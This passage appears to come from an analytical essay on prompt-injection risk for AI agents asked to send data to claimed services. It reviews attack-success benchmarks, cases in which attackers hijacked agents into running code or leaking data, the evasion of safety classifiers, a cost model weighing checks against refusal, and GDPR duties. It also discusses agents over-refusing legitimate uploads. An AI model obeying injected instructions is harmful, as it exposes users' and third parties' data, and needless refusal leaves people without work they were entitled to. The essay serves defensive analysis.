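If the second row averages the same three models, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts. In that case, the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, leaving the classifier almost nothing to stop. Auto-review made much more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded about a third as often with it as without it.

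The comparison between the companies is less reliable. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in each company's own browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Other tests have found more weaknesses in the same Claude models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from the model's system card, where Anthropic describes its safety tests. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Without it, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. The 3.7% rate is about 40 times the average that Trajectory Labs found for unprotected Claude models, so the choice of attacks greatly affects the results.

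A test by the security company Gray Swan gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. Attacks succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%.

OpenAI's own results follow a similar pattern. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of those hidden in outside material. The second figure is the relevant one for claimed services, and it means about one in 35 hidden attacks got through.

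### What zero successes can support

A result of zero does not show that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

The answer for the Trajectory test depends on what counts as an independent attempt. Ten runs of one scenario repeat the same attack on the same task, so they provide much less evidence than ten different attacks would.

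| Assumption | *n* | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 new attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 720 | 0.4% | 34% |
| Only the scenarios are independent | 72 | 4.1% | 98% |

The right upper bound for each model probably lies between the two. Even the lower figure would worry a company whose agents read thousands of emails from strangers, though the true rate for those attacks could be far lower.

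Both bounds also assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adjust them when newer models resisted, though a real attacker would. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that later in 2026 Johann Rehberger got Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts, depending on the version of the attack.

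OpenAI's figures also show that attacks succeed more often when the attacker can adapt them to the model. GPT-5.6 resisted every recorded attack from a 2025 competition in which people tried to trick agents. When GPT-Red could write new attacks in the same scenarios and revise them against the model, just under 4% of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the automated attacker found a working attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. An agent's record against past human attackers may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do against a determined attacker with a similar tool.

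Wallace and colleagues tried to make their own test harder in a different way, by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and testing it on the stronger half. They also kept some kinds of task, including all agentic coding, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the test where it did best. That is a large improvement over earlier models, but still far too low if the model's resistance is the only thing keeping strangers out of a user's mailbox.

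### The cost to genuine services

All these results count only attacks, so, like the phishing trials, they cannot separate better judgement from greater suspicion.

In Apollo's test, the classifier went from catching 88% of the attacks to catching 93%. Suppose it had wrongly blocked 10% of uploads to genuine but unfamiliar services before the changes and 16% afterwards. Its d′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, would have been about 2.5 both times, and all of the improvement would have come from greater caution. If it had still blocked only 10%, d′ would have risen to about 2.8. Anthropic's article doesn't give the false-alarm rates needed to work out how much of the improvement came from better discrimination.

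Some real improvement is likely in that case because Anthropic gave the classifier new facts. A classifier given only a command to send code can't determine whether the repository is public. With that information, it can block more leaks and stop fewer routine transfers.

Anthropic offers one piece of indirect evidence about false alarms. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, although the figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. It still limits how common mistaken blocks can be. If each session had 50 actions and blocks occurred independently, the classifier would have blocked only about 0.2% of actions in total. But most actions in a coding session don't involve a new service, so a classifier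 could have a very low false-alarm rate overall and still block a large share of legitimate first-time uploads.

OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals with purpose-built tasks, and that the model's normal abilities did not suffer. It concludes that the model resists malicious instructions better and has not just learned to refuse, but it gives no figures for these tests. The conclusion is plausible for ordinary work, because the defenders in GPT-Red's training also had to complete the user's task. However, it doesn't show how the model treats an unfamiliar service that the task needs.

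A direct test would use pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the finance department's supplier list includes a certain validation service. In both versions, the same guide would tell the agent to send receipts to that service. The agent would have access to the list, but the guide would not mention it. A model that sent the receipts in both versions would be too trusting, and one that refused in both would be too suspicious. To do well on both, a model would have to check the list.

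Training cannot help a model whose only evidence is the guide. Even a maximally intelligent model could not tell from the guide whether the finance department hired a firm last month. OpenAI expects such a model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says that using one is not always feasible or worth the cost.

Training can make the model more likely to look for that information, and to ask somebody when it finds none. To do this, developers would have to reward more than refusal. A model that declines the upload and files an incomplete claim has resisted a possible attack, but the employee gets no money. A model that finds the firm on the supplier list and sends the four receipts has done the job. If the firm isn't listed, the model can save a draft and explain why. If training rewards filing an incomplete claim as much as checking the list and saving a draft, the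 model has little incentive to learn to check.

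## When a check is worth its cost

When an agent is given a claimed service, it can send the data, run an automated check first, ask the user, or decline. Looking up the validation firm on the supplier list takes a little computing time, and asking the employee takes some of their attention. Whether either is worth doing depends on how likely the service is to be false and how much harm a false one could do.

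### Four choices compared

Let *p* be the chance that the service is malicious, *L* the loss if a malicious service gets the data, and *b* the benefit if a genuine one does. A check or a question costs *c*, stops a share *h* of malicious services and wrongly stops a share *f* of genuine ones. The expected value of each choice, meaning its average result over many similar cases, is:

- Send: (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*
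- Check or ask: (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*b* − *p*(1 − *h*)*L* − *c*
- Decline: 0

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful upload saves the employee $5 worth of time, a false service would do $2,000 of damage on average, and one service in 200 is false (*p* = 0.5%). An automated check costs $0.20, catches 90% of false services and wrongly blocks 5% of genuine ones. Asking the employee costs $1 of their time and catches 13.6% of false services, the share of dangerous commands that people refused in Anthropic's test. This generously assumes that the employee never refuses a genuine service.

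| Choice | Value if *p* = 0.5% | Value if *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Send | −$5.03 | $4.80 |
| Check automatically | $3.53 | $4.53 |
| Ask the user | −$4.67 | $3.83 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

In the first column, sending without a check loses money even though 199 services in 200 are genuine, because the loss from a false service is 400 times the benefit from a genuine one. With the automated check, false alarms reduce the benefit to $4.73. False services that the check misses take away another $1.00, and running the check costs $0.20.

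In the second column, only one service in 10,000 is false, and the agent does better to send the data without checking. Checking first becomes equally good when *p* is about 0.025%, or one in 4,000. Above about 2.2%, the check misses too many false services and the agent should decline. Asking the user is not the best choice at any value of *p*, because users refuse too few false services to justify the dollar it costs to ask.

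Declining is worth $0 only if the employee doesn't then upload the receipts by hand, which has the same value as sending.

### What changes the answer

The sensitivity of the data matters most. If *p* stays at 0.5%, sending without a check is best when the possible loss is below about $100, checking is best from there to about $9,000, and declining is best above that. A restaurant receipt may well fall in the first range, and the keys to a company's cloud account could easily fall in the last.

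*L* also depends on whether anyone can undo the disclosure. A company can cancel a leaked password or card number, unlike a home address or a diagnosis. But it has to notice the leak first, and ShadowLeak left the employer no clear traces.

Some of the loss may fall on people who never chose to use an agent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission's *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) points out that people who write to someone whose mailbox has an agent in it probably don't know the agent is there. The statement is mainly about AI training, but the point also applies here. An agent that counted only its own user's losses would take too many risks with other people's data.

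*p* depends on who made the claim. A service that the developer built into the agent is much less likely to be false than one from a stranger's email. If one in ten services from a source were false, even the automated check would be worth about −$16, and the agent should decline. But if the agent also finds the firm on the finance department's own page, *p* falls from 10% to about 0.18% by the earlier Bayes calculation, and sending is then worth $1.29.

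Asking the user would be more worthwhile if users were more attentive. If they blocked 59.6% of unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of necessary ones, as in Yan's experiment, asking would be worth −$0.36 at *p* = 0.5%, still slightly worse than declining. To match the automated check, users would have to stop over 95% of false services without refusing any genuine ones.

The two can be combined, so that the software refers suspicious services to a person instead of blocking them. This would raise a question for only about one upload in 18. If somebody in the finance department always answers correctly, again at a cost of $1, the value rises from $3.53 to $3.72. If the question goes to a user who refuses 13.6% of false services, the value falls to −$4.06, because the user approves most of the false services that the check caught. Users may be more attentive when questions are rare, but they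 would have to be much more attentive for referral to be better than blocking.

### Herley's case against security advice

The hard part is estimating *p* and *L*, and people who work in security may be inclined to set both too high. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore security advice are often being rational, because following it would cost them more than the attacks do. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a test. If an attack does harm *H* to each victim, and a piece of advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*, the advice is worth following only if

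cost < Δ*p* × *H*

Herley applied the test to the advice that people should read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing. If each of the roughly 180 million adults then online in the United States spent a minute a day doing this, their time would cost $15.9 billion a year, valued at twice the minimum wage. Herley put direct losses from phishing at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per person, and the time victims spent sorting out the damage at another $96 million. Reading addresses would therefore cost about 100 times as much as phishing did, even if it prevented every attack.

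Herley also objected to judging advice by the worst possible outcome. Most people who ignore a warning come to no harm, and they know it. So for the expense claim, *L* should be the average loss when a false service gets the receipts. Basing it on the worst identity theft on record would make almost any check look worthwhile.

The argument is strong against frequent approval prompts, which use up the same human attention as reading addresses. It is weaker against automated checks because computing time is cheap, but it still applies to them somewhat. In the example, wrongly blocking 5% of genuine services costs $0.25 per genuine upload, more than the $0.20 needed to run the check. When *p* is 0.01%, the expected loss from sending without a check is only $0.20, so even a perfect check at that price would only break even.

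### Attackers adapt

One reply to Herley is that *p* depends partly on what agents do. If developers removed their checks because false services were rare, inventing one would become more profitable, and more attackers would try. In the example, the check would be worth its cost again if *p* rose from 0.01% to just 0.025%.

Herley gives some evidence that attackers respond to defences. Early phishing sites often had bare numeric addresses, so experts told people to watch for those. Attackers moved to misspelled company names, and when experts warned about those too, attackers put the correct name in the wrong part of the address. Herley used this history to show why advice keeps getting longer and less useful. The history only partly supports the reply, because it shows attackers getting around a defence, not becoming more numerous where there is none. How quickly *p* would rise is unknown.

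Agents probably make the problem worse because a trick that works on one can work on every copy. Suppose an attacker spends $500 on a convincing false service and earns $10 from each agent it deceives. The attacker must deceive 50 agents to break even. If agents run no checks and are all deceived, that takes 50 targets, but a check that stops 90% of attempts raises the number to 500. Some attackers would then not try, which would also protect people whose agents don't check.

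But the copies also share the same check, so a story that gets past it once can probably do so again. Against that story, the 90% catch rate could fall to zero, and at *p* = 0.5% the check would be worth −$5.47, less than sending without one. Checking the supplier list is less vulnerable to this than looking for suspicious wording, because rewording the story doesn't change the list.

Neither argument justifies the same check everywhere. Herley's argument is a good reason not to interrupt an employee over a restaurant receipt, while the reply to it supports keeping automated checks on valuable data even when nobody has seen an attack for a while, since the checks may be preventing attacks.

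### Sending less

An agent can often reduce *L* by sending only some of the user's data, even if it learns nothing more about the service.

Suppose the agent removes the employee's home address and card details from the hotel bill, which reduces the possible loss from $2,000 to $50. At *p* = 0.5%, sending the redacted bill without a check is worth $4.73, compared with $3.53 for sending the full bill after a check. The real validation firm might reject a redacted bill, but redaction is still the better choice if at least 76% of genuine services would accept it. The agent has to delete the details from the file, because a black box drawn over them may leave the text underneath.

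Sometimes the agent can get the answer without sending any personal data. In OpenAI's tax-credit example, it could look up the income limits on the tax authority's website and compare them with the user's income. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide by Spain's data-protection regulator, gives a similar example about receiving data. To check whether an employee is on an event's guest list, an agent could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. The guide also recommends limiting the data at each step of a task. A tool that corrects an email's grammar needs the text but not the recipient's name.

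A third option is for the agent to upload an invented receipt as a test and see whether the service returns a reference number. This can reveal that an address is dead or that the service requires a different kind of file before the agent sends any real data. A reference number is little evidence that the service is honest, because an attacker can return one too. An invented receipt could also end up in the employer's accounts as a false claim, so the agent should send one only if the service has a test mode.

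All three methods are limited in the case of the expense claim, because a firm checking for duplicate receipts needs the dates, amounts and business names, which may be enough to identify who took the trip.

### What data-protection law requires

The calculation would let an employer sacrifice a colleague's privacy for its own convenience. In the European Union, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, limits this.

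According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the law covers organisations established in the EU, wherever they process the data. It also covers organisations elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It exempts individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes. Somebody whose agent books a family holiday is therefore probably exempt, though the companies that run the agent may not be. The employer in the expense claim is not exempt. It is the controller, which means it decides why and how to use the personal data.

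Three of the controller's duties are directly relevant to claimed services. Article 5(1)(f) requires appropriate security, including protection against unauthorised use. Article 32 requires security measures that suit the risk. Article 28 applies when the employer has another company handle data on its behalf, as the validation firm would. The employer may use only companies "providing sufficient guarantees" that they will meet the law's requirements, and must have a contract with them.

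Article 32 resembles the expected-value calculation because it takes into account the cost of security measures and the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 28 has no such balance, so the employer could not let its agent send personal data to an unvetted firm even if only one service in 10,000 were false. But the employer vets each firm once, when hiring it, so the agent only has to check whether that has happened. This is one more reason to give the agent access to the supplier list.

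When the recipient uses the data for its own purposes, as an insurer does with a medical bill, AEPD treats it as a separate controller, and the sender needs a legal basis for the disclosure. AEPD also warns against letting an agent consent to a service's terms without some control, because this could create a legal relationship that the user doesn't know about.

If an intruder's service received the receipts, the employer would probably have a personal data breach. It would generally have to report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless harm to the people concerned was unlikely. The cost of reporting it belongs in *L*.

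Regulators began to apply these duties to agents in 2026. AEPD's February guide recommends a catalogue of approved services that also serves as an allowlist, partly to stop agents from calling services that a model has made up. It lists malicious addresses disguised as compliance systems as a threat, which matches ShadowLeak. It also warns against piling up security measures without evidence that they work, and Herley would agree.

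Other guidance is less settled. In January, Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, published a report that holds organisations responsible for the agents they use. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report is explicitly not guidance. In May the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents during 2026/27. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, describes draft guidelines from August that would separate an agent's permission to read data from its permission to transmit it. The Council of Europe, which is not part of the EU, planned to adopt the guidelines in November. The guidelines explain an existing treaty and add no new obligations.

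The Spanish AEPD guide and the Council of Europe's draft both call for human review before an agent takes an irreversible action, and AEPD counts sending a communication as one. Under both, a reviewer who approves everything would not be enough. AEPD says reviewers need the time, information and authority to overrule the agent, and the organisation should regularly audit whether their review works. An employer whose staff refused only 13.6% of dangerous requests would struggle to pass such an audit.
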